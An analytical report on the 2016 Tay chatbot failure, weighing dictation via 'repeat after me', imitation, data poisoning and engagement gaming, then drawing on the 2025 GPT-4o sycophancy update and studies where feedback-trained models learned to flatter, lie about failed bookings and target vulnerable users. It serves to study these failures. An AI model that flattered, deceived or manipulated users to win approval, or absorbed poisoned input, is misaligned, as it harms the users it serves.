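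Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets on the morning of 24 March, after Tay had signed off. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) says the deletions took hours. They removed much of the evidence, so accounts of what Tay wrote rely heavily on screenshots and cached pages. Thomas warns that many of the screenshots came from the trolls themselves.

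### The apology and the accidental return

Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. In a 24 March statement quoted in The Verge, the company described Tay as a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". The same day, a spokesperson told eWeek, for *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Lee's apology of 25 March added that the attackers had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Both explanations could be true, but the first statement suggests that the chatbot was learning as intended from the wrong people, while Lee's suggests a specific flaw that engineers could fix.

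In his apology, Microsoft's head of research took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He said Tay would return only when the company was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

"Coordinated" fairly describes the later part of the day, when people were sharing instructions. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reports that groups on the forums 4chan and 8chan took part, and that others joined in once they saw what Tay could be made to post. But the threads that Thomas read show no plan before the phrase became known. This looks more like a trick that spread quickly than an attack organised in advance.

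On 30 March Tay started tweeting again. Microsoft said it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing (The Star, *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter*, 2016). Tay was soon posting "You are too fast, please take a rest..." several times a second, and the posts took over the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, according to Fortune (2016).

Engadget's *Microsoft's Tay AI makes brief, baffling return to Twitter* (2016) explains that Tay was replying to its own tweets. Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* guessed that the message was an automatic reply to anyone who wrote too often. If so, once Tay had sent the message to its own account, the program would have treated it as coming from a user who was writing too fast and sent the same reply again. This would have required neither learning nor a hostile user. Microsoft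 made the account private within minutes.

*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (Bishop, 2020) describes Tay's return as the release of a "patched" version that behaved as badly as before. This conflicts with Microsoft's statement that the return was an accident. Fortune reports that Tay was not posting racist messages this time, although one tweet was about smoking drugs in front of the police.

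Instead of relaunching Tay, Microsoft released a successor, Zo, in December 2016. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) describes Zo as a "politically correct" version. Zo's designers made it shut down conversations about politics and religion, and if a user persisted, it left with a line such as "im better than u bye". Zo still called the Qur'an violent in a 2017 conversation about healthcare. By 2018 it would not engage with any mention of the Qur'an or the Torah, friendly or hostile, but would still discuss Christianity. Microsoft shut Zo down in stages during 2019.

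### Text repeated on request

flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a blog post by the person whose findings had prompted Thomas to investigate, describes how dictation worked. A user wrote "repeat after me", Tay replied that it would do its best, the user sent some text, and Tay posted the same text. The user could then publish a screenshot of the last step alone, so that Tay appeared to have written the message itself.

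According to the flyingpenguin post, an analysis of tens of thousands of tweets found that dictation was "almost always" the cause of the objectionable ones. The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. This is good evidence that dictation produced a large share of the worst messages, but neither source gives a count. The post describes its published examples as a small, non-random sample.

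BuzzFeed News found a case in which a user tried to get Tay to make an anti-Semitic remark and Tay replied that it did not comment on such issues. The user then wrote "repeat after me" with the remark, and Tay repeated it. Whatever caused the first refusal evidently did not apply to repeated text.

Tay both composed replies and repeated text, which may also explain why reports about its filters differ. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, while Fortune (2016) wrote on 24 March that the company apparently had no automated filters for specific terms. Both reports could be right if the filters checked only the replies Tay composed.

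It is also unclear whether Tay kept dictated text. Thomas first wrote that it did, and that Tay could reuse and remix the text in later conversations. He then withdrew the claim because he found no evidence that any of the text had reappeared. He could not rule out such reuse, since Microsoft was deleting tweets and no outsider could easily check all 96,000. But if Tay discarded the text after posting it once, many of the most notorious messages involved no learning.

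### Replies that Tay composed

Tay generated some of its offensive replies itself. In an otherwise unremarkable conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found a cached copy of the thread, in which nobody had asked Tay to repeat anything.

He thought the sentence was typical of a program that draws on a large body of text and combines related terms in the wrong way. He suggested that the same pattern could have produced a sentence about Gervais learning religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. That sentence would be just as confused, but readers tend to overlook such mistakes or find some reasonable meaning in them.

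Other replies contradicted each other. The Verge found that Tay had called Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman, a hero in one tweet and denied that she was a real woman in another. It also found that nobody had dictated either tweet. Tay called feminism a cult, and elsewhere said it loved feminism. One would expect such contradictions from a program that recombines many people's words without keeping track of its earlier answers. They make it unlikely that the trolls had given Tay a consistent set of extremist views.

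The replies Tay composed could have drawn on text collected before the launch, the wording of the current conversation, or what other users had written earlier that day. IEEE Spectrum cites the Gervais reply as an example of language that Tay picked up from trolls and repeated unprompted, but does not identify an earlier message Tay could have learned it from. People were linking Hitler with atheism online long before Tay, so the text collected before the launch could have been enough to produce the reply.

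A change in Tay's answers to the same question over the day would be better evidence, as would a distinctive phrase from one user appearing in a reply to a stranger. Thomas looked for later uses of dictated text and found none, but users' ordinary messages might have influenced Tay in ways harder to trace.

A critic in MIT Technology Review (2016) wrote that Microsoft had designed Tay to use text from its conversations in both personal replies and public tweets. The critic objected to calling this "learning", because the program only recorded, sliced and reassembled strings of words. The objection is mostly about terminology. If one user's words could change what Tay later wrote to another, this would still count as online learning, however crude the method.

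It is also unclear how often Tay composed offensive replies. IEEE Spectrum says a "troubling percentage" of Tay's messages were abusive, but does not give the percentage or separate composed replies from dictated ones. flyingpenguin points out that The Guardian had nearly 100,000 tweets to choose from and found only a couple of examples of bad learning. The same Gervais tweet appears in many reports, which suggests that striking examples were scarce. But journalists were looking for examples rather than estimating a rate.

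### Canned answers on blocked topics

Tay also gave stock answers on certain subjects. The best-documented is Gamergate, an online controversy in which women in the video game industry faced sustained harassment. Users tried hard to make Tay support it, and The Washington Post shows Tay replying "i think i do" to one of them. Tay then started answering questions about Gamergate with a couple of almost identical messages that condemned it and called for equal treatment of all genders.

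The wording of these answers suggests they were canned. Tay gave different people almost the same two sentences, which would be unlikely if it had composed each reply from fragments. Tay gave similarly safe answers about Eric Garner, a Black man killed by New York police in 2014.

The Washington Post took the Gamergate answers as a sign that Tay's staff had begun to intervene during the day. Thomas attributed them to a rule that the developers had written to thwart trolls, which could have been there from the start. Both tweets the newspaper reproduces date from 23 March, so their dates do not show which explanation is right. A rule triggered by particular words might also have missed the earlier conversation because the user phrased the question differently.

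Someone at Microsoft had anticipated hostile users and prepared answers for some of the subjects they would raise. But the "repeat after me" trick let users write Tay's answers themselves.

### What Microsoft disclosed about the design

Microsoft said quite a lot about Tay, but most of it concerned the chatbot's purpose and preparation.

| Part of the design | What Microsoft said | What it did not publish |
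|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Anonymised public data, plus text by staff who included improvisational comedians | Which data, and how staff cleaned them |
| Learning | More conversation would make Tay "smarter" | The model, and the rule by which conversations changed it |
| Objective | Entertainment and research | Any formula that training maximised |
| Safeguards | "A lot of filtering", user studies with diverse groups, and stress tests | What the filters blocked, and what the tests covered |
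| Failure | A "critical oversight" for "this specific attack" | What the oversight was |

The claim that Tay maximised engagement cannot be verified without knowing its training objective. Microsoft's statement of 24 March described Tay as "designed for human engagement", but a product's purpose may differ from what its training maximises.

The promise that Tay would get smarter is also ambiguous. On the official page, the sentence continues "so the experience can be more personalized for you". Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. According to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*, Tay could keep a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status. Walker (2016) quotes one of Tay's developers as saying that talking to Tay made it better at how it "can speak to you". A separate profile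 for each user would fit all of these statements, and might make Tay ruder to a rude user without changing what it wrote to anyone else.

The Washington Post noted at the time that Lee did not specify what Microsoft had overlooked. He had a good reason not to describe the vulnerability while his engineers were still working on it, but that reason was weaker than usual because the instructions were already on 4chan and the press had reported the trick before he apologised.

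#### Was "repeat after me" built in?

Microsoft has never said whether the developers programmed this behaviour or Tay learned it. IEEE Spectrum states that it was a built-in function, but gives no source. Thomas reasoned that an order to copy text has little to do with conversation, so he guessed that it was a hand-written rule left over from early development, when only engineers were using the chatbot.

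In a second post, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas proposed ALICE, an older open-source chatbot, as the source of the rule. ALICE's replies come from rules written in a language called AIML, each of which pairs a pattern in the user's message with a reply. Thomas found a set of these rules, adapted from a 2001 version, that included the patterns "repeat after me" and "repeat this". He inferred that Microsoft had used ALICE or something similar and had failed to remove the rule.

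His own tests weaken this inference. Under the rule he found for "repeat after me", the chatbot would tell the user to stop playing word games instead of repeating the text. An online version of ALICE answered the same phrase with three dots. Only "repeat this" made ALICE repeat the user's text. The rules show that designers of earlier chatbots had anticipated such requests, but not that Tay used their code.

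The behaviour still seems much more likely to have been built in than learned. Tay acknowledged the request, waited for the next message and copied it exactly, even when the text was something it would not otherwise have posted. This is easy to write as a rule, but would be surprisingly precise for something learned from casual conversation. Fortune also noted on 24 March that chatbots since the 1990s had repeated users' statements to keep them talking.

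An anonymous commenter on Thomas's first post claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay at Microsoft and said it was a search engine with no AI in it. If this is true, Tay may have found most of its replies in a store of existing text instead of generating them. But Thomas could not verify the commenter's identity.

### Why XiaoIce fared better

Microsoft had launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014. Lee's figure of 40 million is the number of users, but some press reports gave it as the number of conversations, which would be far too low. Bishop reports more than 10 billion conversations by August 2015, or about 250 for each of 40 million users. Fortune's launch-day figure of 15 million people includes only those who talked to XiaoIce on the social network Weibo.

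#### Platform

On Twitter, anyone who made Tay post something shocking could show it to a large audience. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* notes that this publicity rewarded malicious users. XiaoIce's users often had more private reasons to talk. Santa Clara University quotes a New York Times report that people turned to XiaoIce when they were heartbroken, had lost a job or were feeling down.

This is probably part of the explanation, but XiaoIce was also on Weibo, where posts can be public, and Tay was also on private messaging services. Tay's known failures come mostly from Twitter, perhaps because outsiders could see what happened there.

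#### Users

Motherboard reports that abusive language was common on Twitter, while XiaoIce never received the kind of abuse in China that Tay did. Harvard's account adds that people like to test the limits of an artificial system. But a chatbot with 40 million users would surely attract some who wanted to break it. If only one in a thousand tried, that would be 40,000 people. Friendlier users could reduce the number of attacks, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole difference. XiaoIce must also have been harder to exploit, or its failures must have drawn less attention.

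#### Moderation

Bishop quotes a 2018 paper on XiaoIce by Microsoft researchers. They wrote that they had carefully cleaned the databases from which XiaoIce drew or learned its replies, and used hand-written responses to avoid offensive ones. They also wrote the rules by hand for most of its special tasks, such as those outside ordinary chat, to keep its behaviour predictable.

These safeguards would plausibly have helped, but the paper came out two years after Tay, so some of them may have been a response to what happened on Twitter. Microsoft also said it had cleaned Tay's data and filtered its output, so any improvement would have to come from doing these things better.

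XiaoIce's developers also had nearly two years to find and fix problems before Tay launched, while Tay was public for only 16 hours. Nobody has published whether XiaoIce had a "repeat after me" function. If it did not, that difference, rather than culture, could explain many of Tay's worst messages.

#### Censorship

According to Harvard's account, observers speculated that extensive free speech protections in the United States explained why Tay failed and XiaoIce did not. Chinese users risk more by posting forbidden material, and Chinese platforms have strong reasons to remove it quickly. This could have discouraged attacks on XiaoIce or hidden them from public view.

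Japan is a problem for this explanation. BuzzFeed News points out that Microsoft's similar chatbot there had no failure like Tay's, although Japan has no comparable system of censorship. In China, XiaoIce went offline in 2017 after a political embarrassment, and it later avoided politically sensitive terms. Evidently neither the censors nor Microsoft's filters had stopped every unwelcome answer before the shutdown.

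The best-supported explanations are the public attention users could get on Twitter and Tay's copying function, because surviving threads show people taking advantage of both. The contribution of moderation or censorship is much harder to judge, because the two chatbots differed in all these ways at once.

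## Whether Tay was maximising engagement

Pedro Domingos gave the clearest statement of the view that Tay gamed its specification. He told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that Tay had discovered that "the best way to maximize engagement is to spew out racist insults". The reporter wrote the preceding sentence, which says that Tay's objective was to engage people. The article explains why objective functions are hard to write outside games and cites no source for Tay's design.

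Domingos's claim requires four things to be true:

1. Tay had an objective that rewarded engagement.
2. The program was optimising that objective during its 16 hours online.
3. Offensive replies scored higher than inoffensive ones.
4. Tay wrote more offensive replies because they scored higher.

If all four claims are true, Tay achieved a high score without being the entertaining companion Microsoft intended, which would be specification gaming. If any of them is false, the offensive messages need another explanation.

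### A product goal and a training objective

Microsoft's statement, reported by Fortune, that Tay was "designed for human engagement" describes a product goal. So does the phrase "designed to engage and entertain people" in a user's copy of Tay's web page on Product Hunt. A product goal can differ from the objective that an algorithm optimises. A chatbot meant to engage people might learn only to predict how a person would answer a message, without ever being scored on how its users responded.

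The best evidence that Tay had an engagement objective comes from Microsoft's other chatbots. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and Gao (2018) say they optimised XiaoIce for long-term engagement. They treated a conversation as a series of decisions and measured success by the expected number of turns per session, which averaged 23. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Tay's successor Zo, mainly measured how many sessions a person started and how many exchanges each session contained. Tay's developers could plausibly have measured something similar.

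But measuring engagement is different from training on it. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports that XiaoIce improved over three years through a series of technical upgrades. Engineers who compare two versions and keep the one with longer conversations are optimising engagement, but the program need not change between upgrades, so this process could not have turned Tay offensive within a day.

Measures of engagement can also conflict. Among Zo's most active users, those who had very long conversations started fewer of them, and those who started the most had shorter ones. An insult that provokes ten angry replies and then drives the user away for good would lengthen that conversation but reduce the number of conversations the user starts. The best way to maximise engagement therefore depends on the measure chosen.

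### Learning within 16 hours

Microsoft expected Tay to improve through conversation, but did not say whether the program would adjust itself after every exchange or whether staff would read the logs and retrain it later.

The short time online does not rule out live optimisation. Suppose Tay chose between mild and provocative replies, and users answered 30% of the mild ones and 40% of the provocative ones. A few hundred tries of each would usually reveal the difference, and Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets. But Tay would have had to record the responses and use them to choose later replies, and Lee does not mention this in his post.

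### Whether offensive replies scored higher

Shocking messages may well have attracted more responses, but Domingos gives no figures, and simply counting responses could be misleading. A troll might send twenty messages coaxing Tay into a slur and another ten celebrating, but might have kept writing no matter how Tay replied. Measuring the slur's effect would require comparing the responses that followed it with those that followed a milder reply to the same sort of user at the same point in the conversation.

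Screenshots on 4chan and news reports helped make Tay notorious, but a program that counted replies on Twitter would not have registered them, so this attention could not have affected a score.

### Why imitation could look the same

eWeek reported that Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating racially and politically charged conversations of its own. This fits the pursuit of engagement, but it also fits a program that reuses what people say to it.

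The two explanations make different predictions. Suppose 10% of users' messages are offensive at first and 30% after the trolls arrive, while the program's offensive replies always get twice as many responses as its other replies. A program that imitates its users would go from about 10% offensive replies to about 30%. A program that maximises responses would move towards 100%, and would start doing so before the trolls arrived.

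Tay's known replies do not look much like those of a system maximising engagement. Tay both praised and attacked feminism, and it condemned Gamergate in stock sentences when users wanted the opposite. This is only weak evidence against Domingos's claim, because a hand-written rule probably produced the stock sentences and would have overridden anything the program had learned.

A bigger problem for his claim is that users dictated a large share of Tay's worst messages, so there is no need to suppose that Tay had learned which words would score well.

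### Records that would settle the question

Microsoft could test each part of the claim if it still has the right records.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Design documents and training code | Whether any objective included users' responses |
| Copies of the program from the start and end of the day | Whether its weights, rules or stored replies changed |
| Each reply with its score and the responses it received | Whether offensive replies scored higher |
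| A timed log that separates composed replies from dictated ones | Whether Tay composed more offensive replies as the day went on |

Engineers with a working copy of the program could also replay the day's messages twice, once with the real scores and once with the scores shuffled. If Tay became equally offensive both times, the scores were not the cause.

Some of these records may no longer exist. CIO reported that Microsoft could keep anonymised data and conversations for up to a year. If the company kept to that limit, the logs were gone by late March 2017, almost a year before Domingos's remark appeared. The limit probably didn't cover design documents or code.

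### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers have since trained other chatbots on their users' approval, and some have published the results. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

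OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give responses. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A signal can lose influence even if nobody alters it. Suppose the total reward is

*R* = (1 − *w*) × *P* + *w* × *U*,

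where *P* is the primary signal, *U* is the users' rating and *w* is the weight on that rating. OpenAI did not publish its formula or weights, so these numbers are invented:

| Answer | *P* | *U* | *R* at *w* = 0.2 | *R* at *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The candid answer leads the flattering one by 0.3 − 0.8*w*. Once *w* exceeds 0.375, training favours the flattering answer, although it still scores lower on the primary signal.

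OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April, three days before the longer one. It attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as something OpenAI already used to shape its models, while the later account calls them an additional reward signal. Perhaps OpenAI had previously used them in some other way.

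#### What the tests missed

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users.

The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a response that won approval through flattery would do well on both the test and the new reward.

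Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

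These accounts are much better evidence of the mechanism than anything published about Tay, because OpenAI trained the model and identified the reward itself. However, they do not isolate the reward's effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and neither account includes a comparison with a version that lacked the thumbs signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

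#### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) concludes that it arises mainly in earlier stages, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate selected answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites conflicting results on whether models are sycophantic after learning to predict text. It also describes an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

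*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. It proves that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among a model's highly rated answers than among its answers overall. Suppose 20 of 100 typical answers from a model are flattering, including 5 of the 10 rated highest. Training the model to imitate those ten would raise the share of flattering answers from 20% to 50%. If only one of the ten were flattering, the share would fall to 10%. A model can therefore learn to flatter in earlier training, and the ratings then determine whether it does so more often.

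### Simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced more extreme behaviour a few months before the GPT-4o update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. In each round, Llama talked to simulated users, and another language model produced the users' ratings. The researchers then trained Llama on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

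| Setting | Why harmful behaviour earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Users wanted support for harmful desires | To encourage them |
| Booking | Users could not see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice | Users who chose a harmful action had a good experience at first | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Users liked agreement | To agree with extreme views |

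Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. In a further experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them. This policy earns the most reward because it pleases the 2% without displeasing the other 98%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

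The remedies were unreliable too. Adding safety examples did little to prevent harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking setting it taught the model to discourage users from taking their trips instead of lying to them.

Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems and built the users' weaknesses into the simulation. Their results show what training on exploitable feedback can produce, but do not measure how often real people give such feedback. They acknowledge that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic.

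Williams and colleagues also discuss a real chatbot made by the company Chai Research. The chatbot's published conversations resembled the harmful ones in their experiments. Chai had described in a paper how it rewarded chatbots for engagement, and this kind of document is missing for Tay. Even so, Williams and colleagues wrote only that this training could have caused the chatbot's behaviour.

### Real users

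In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with real users of Meta's chatbot. Users leave heart-shaped "Love" reactions on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The researchers used these reactions to train a reward model, a network that predicts ratings, to estimate the chance that a response would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

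| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye too often. When one user kept typing gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. The training rewarded goodbyes even though they may not have caused the hearts, just as a slur may not cause a long conversation with a troll.

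Hearts rose only slightly in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, while replies containing "bye" rose from 720 to 2,800. But the versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so the comparison is good evidence that training on user approval caused the change, which OpenAI's accounts cannot establish.

Meta's chatbot became more cheerful and OpenAI's more flattering, as one would expect when users reward responses they like. Neither learned to insult people. A score that counted replies might reward insults more, because an angry reply would count as much as a friendly one.

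El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a setting closer to Tay's, although their simulated users also chose the posts they preferred. Two small language models wrote social media posts about news articles, and training favoured the posts that users chose. With a method that also trained the models to predict users' comments, the share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for a Qwen model but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for a Llama model. Encouragement of harmful behaviour rose slightly in both. Optimising for an audience can therefore make a model worse in one way and better in another, and it would not necessarily have made Tay racist.

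### From a plausible mechanism to Tay

These studies make it plausible that a chatbot optimising users' responses could learn to behave badly, but they cannot show that Tay was such a chatbot. Suppose each of the four parts of Domingos's claim has a 70% chance of being true if the parts before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Even if later research made us certain that a program with such an objective would follow its score, the chance would rise only to 0.7³, or about 34%.

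Evidence from other chatbots can do little to reduce the remaining uncertainty about Tay. A 70% probability that Tay was optimising engagement while it was online is probably too high, since Microsoft's stated goal for the product does not imply it. Domingos could still be right about some of the replies that Tay composed, but dictation by users better explains many of the worst messages.

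## Learning from hostile users

Tay may have posted offensive messages because it repeated what hostile users told it to say, or because it learned to talk as they did. Either explanation is simpler than the pursuit of engagement, and both are compatible with Microsoft's account of a coordinated attack. Lee also said that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people". He could have meant that Tay used people's messages as training data, or only that it matched the tone of the messages it was answering.

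### Imitation without a sense of what is inappropriate

Roman Yampolskiy, who headed a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, told the technology site TechRepublic that Tay's failure "was to be expected". He said that a system designed to learn from its users will come to reflect their behaviour, so people have to teach it explicitly what is not appropriate, as they do with children. Louis Rosenberg, the founder of Unanimous AI, compared Tay to a parrot in a seedy bar that repeats bad words without knowing what they mean.

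A program that learns by predicting what people write illustrates Yampolskiy's point. A common loss for a message *m* is −log *p*(*m*), where *p*(*m*) is the probability the program gave that message. If 5% of people's replies to some question are insults, the program minimises its average loss by giving insults a probability of 5%. The formula is the same for a slur and a greeting, so any standard of what is inappropriate has to come from elsewhere, such as a filter or cleaner data. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether Tay used a loss like this.

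This kind of failure can happen without hostile users. Yampolskiy pointed out that IBM's question-answering system Watson started swearing after learning the Urban Dictionary, an online dictionary of slang.

His explanation fits Tay only in part, because Tay did have filters and some canned answers, and users dictated many of the worst messages.

Yampolskiy later seems to have changed his view of how foreseeable the failure was. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) class Tay as an accidental failure that arose when Microsoft conceived or designed the product and was preventable with some difficulty. They define an accidental failure as one that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and a negligent failure as one that people could have foreseen but did not. If Tay's behaviour was to be expected, "negligent" would be the better label.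 They class the 2010 stock market "flash crash" as both accidental and malicious, but they do not class Tay as malicious. They acknowledge that such judgements are partly subjective.

If Tay learned by imitation, its behaviour was arguably specification gaming, because copying the trolls would have satisfied an imitation objective without giving Microsoft the chatbot it wanted. But the users, not the program, would have been exploiting the flaw in that objective.

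### Echo, context and data

Suppose a chatbot draws each reply from the probabilities

π(reply | *c*; θ).

Here *c* is the context, which is everything the program reads before it answers, including its standing instructions and earlier messages in the conversation. θ is what the program has stored from its training data, such as a network's weights or a collection of phrases. A user can change *c*, change θ, or bypass the calculation with a command that makes the program copy text.

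| Mechanism | What a user might do | Where the effect appears |
|---|---|---|
| Echo command | Tell the chatbot to repeat "bananas are poisonous" | In that one post |
| Context | Complain about bananas for ten messages, then ask which fruit to buy | In replies within that conversation |
| Data | Send the claim many times to a chatbot that trains on its conversations | In later replies to strangers |

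Data poisoning requires someone to deliberately change the data a system learns from. But people might also teach an AI system something bad without intending to, as the Future of Life Institute (2016) pointed out in an essay on Tay. The institute added that the source of bad behaviour may be hard to trace, because the behaviour could come from thousands of small things learned from many people.

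Security specialists make a similar distinction. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI has one entry, *Poison Training Data*, for changes to the data or labels that a model learns from, and another, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, for attempts to manipulate what a language model reads when it answers. NIST, the US standards institute, also separates the two. According to an OECD summary, its taxonomy sorts attacks partly by the stage of a system's life at which they occur, and lists prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model will read, separately from poisoning. NIST's example of poisoning, as SecurityWeek describes it, closely resembles Tay's case. An attacker plants many instances of inappropriate language in conversation records so that a chatbot will treat it as common speech.

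The distinction between manipulating a chatbot's context and poisoning its training data is less clear when the chatbot has memory. MITRE counts stored memories as context, although they can affect the chatbot's behaviour long after the conversation in which a user planted them. The damage should stay with that user if the program keeps a separate memory for each person, but planting something in a memory shared by everyone would have much the same effect as poisoning the training data.

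### Whether users poisoned Tay's data

Two security references treat Tay as a case of poisoning. The Adversarial Threat Matrix, a collection of attacks on machine learning systems, lists it as "Tay Poisoning" and says that Tay used its conversations as training data and that users corrupted this data in a coordinated attack. The online database PromptRiskDB adds that the attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset towards offensive language.

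The claim about "repeat after me" is the more doubtful one. It depends on Tay having kept the dictated text and used it in later replies. Russell Thomas made the same claim on Exploring Possibility Space, then withdrew it for lack of evidence. He disagreed with experts who blamed ordinary trolling, arguing that such trolling had not poisoned Tay in the first few hours. However, a gradual change in Tay's replies would have been hard to spot from forum threads.

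The Verge suggested that some of what people told Tay was "sinking in", but its example was the reply about Ricky Gervais, which Tay could have based on older text. When Tay briefly returned a week later, it reportedly posted nothing racist. Microsoft had had a week to clean the data, however, so this isn't evidence against lasting poisoning.

Trolls can poison a chatbot that learns from conversation. Thomas quotes a developer whose own chatbot "went casually racist" a day or two after activation. The developer used the logs to trace the change to one particularly vitriolic person. After a few months of further conversations, the chatbot had improved a lot but still occasionally said something racist. Although this is an anonymous anecdote from a web forum, it is better evidence of learning than the public accounts of Tay, because the developer could read the logs and the effect outlasted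 the original conversations.

### How a small group can outweigh a crowd

According to MIT Technology Review, one fix people suggested for Tay was to stop it from learning from a single user. An invented example shows how much this might help, though it does not model Tay itself.

Suppose 90,000 ordinary users send one message each, spread evenly over 9,000 phrases, so that each phrase arrives 10 times. Another 100 users coordinate to send the same new phrase 100 times each. Their phrase arrives 10,000 times, which makes it 10% of all messages and 1,000 times as common as any other phrase. The designers might respond by counting each user only once.

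| Counting rule | Count for the coordinated phrase | Count for each ordinary phrase | Coordinated phrase's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 10,000 | 10 | 10% |
| Each user once | 100 | 10 | 0.11% |

The new rule cuts the phrase's share to 100 / 90,100, or about 0.11%, but the phrase is still ten times as common as any other, so a program that always picks the most common phrase would still say it. A program that picks phrases in proportion to their counts would say it about once in 900 replies instead of once in 10. Even then, if the program posted 96,000 messages in a day, about 107 would contain the phrase.

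Counting each user once makes an attack harder. If every message counts, one person can create the most common phrase by sending it 11 times. Under the new rule, that takes 11 people, or one person with 11 accounts. A stricter rule might ignore any phrase sent by 100 or fewer users. This would block the attack, but it would also discard all 9,000 ordinary phrases. If the attackers controlled 10,000 accounts and sent one message from each, their share would be 10% whether the system counted messages or users.

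The even spread of ordinary messages makes the attack look easier than it would usually be. If 5,000 people had typed "hello", 100 attackers could not have made their phrase the most common overall. But a chatbot also has to learn which reply suits which message, and it may have only a handful of ordinary replies to learn from on an obscure subject, so a small group of attackers would have the best chance there.

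### Separating helpful users from trolls

Counting each user once gives trolls as much weight as trustworthy users. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) tried to work out which users a system should trust. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, they trained a program to classify messages as safe or unsafe, using examples that simulated users had labelled. Half of the users were helpers, who always gave the right label. The other half were trolls, who in the main test gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all the labels were wrong.

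To find the wrong labels, the researchers split the data into parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other parts and compared its predictions for that part with the users' labels. A disagreement suggested that the user's label was wrong. They could then remove the suspicious example, remove everything from a user whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, or combine the two methods.

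The table gives the final program's error rate on clean test data. "Gaslight trolls" send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and always label them safe.

| Method | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Combine both | 12% | 28% |
| Remove trolls' data with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

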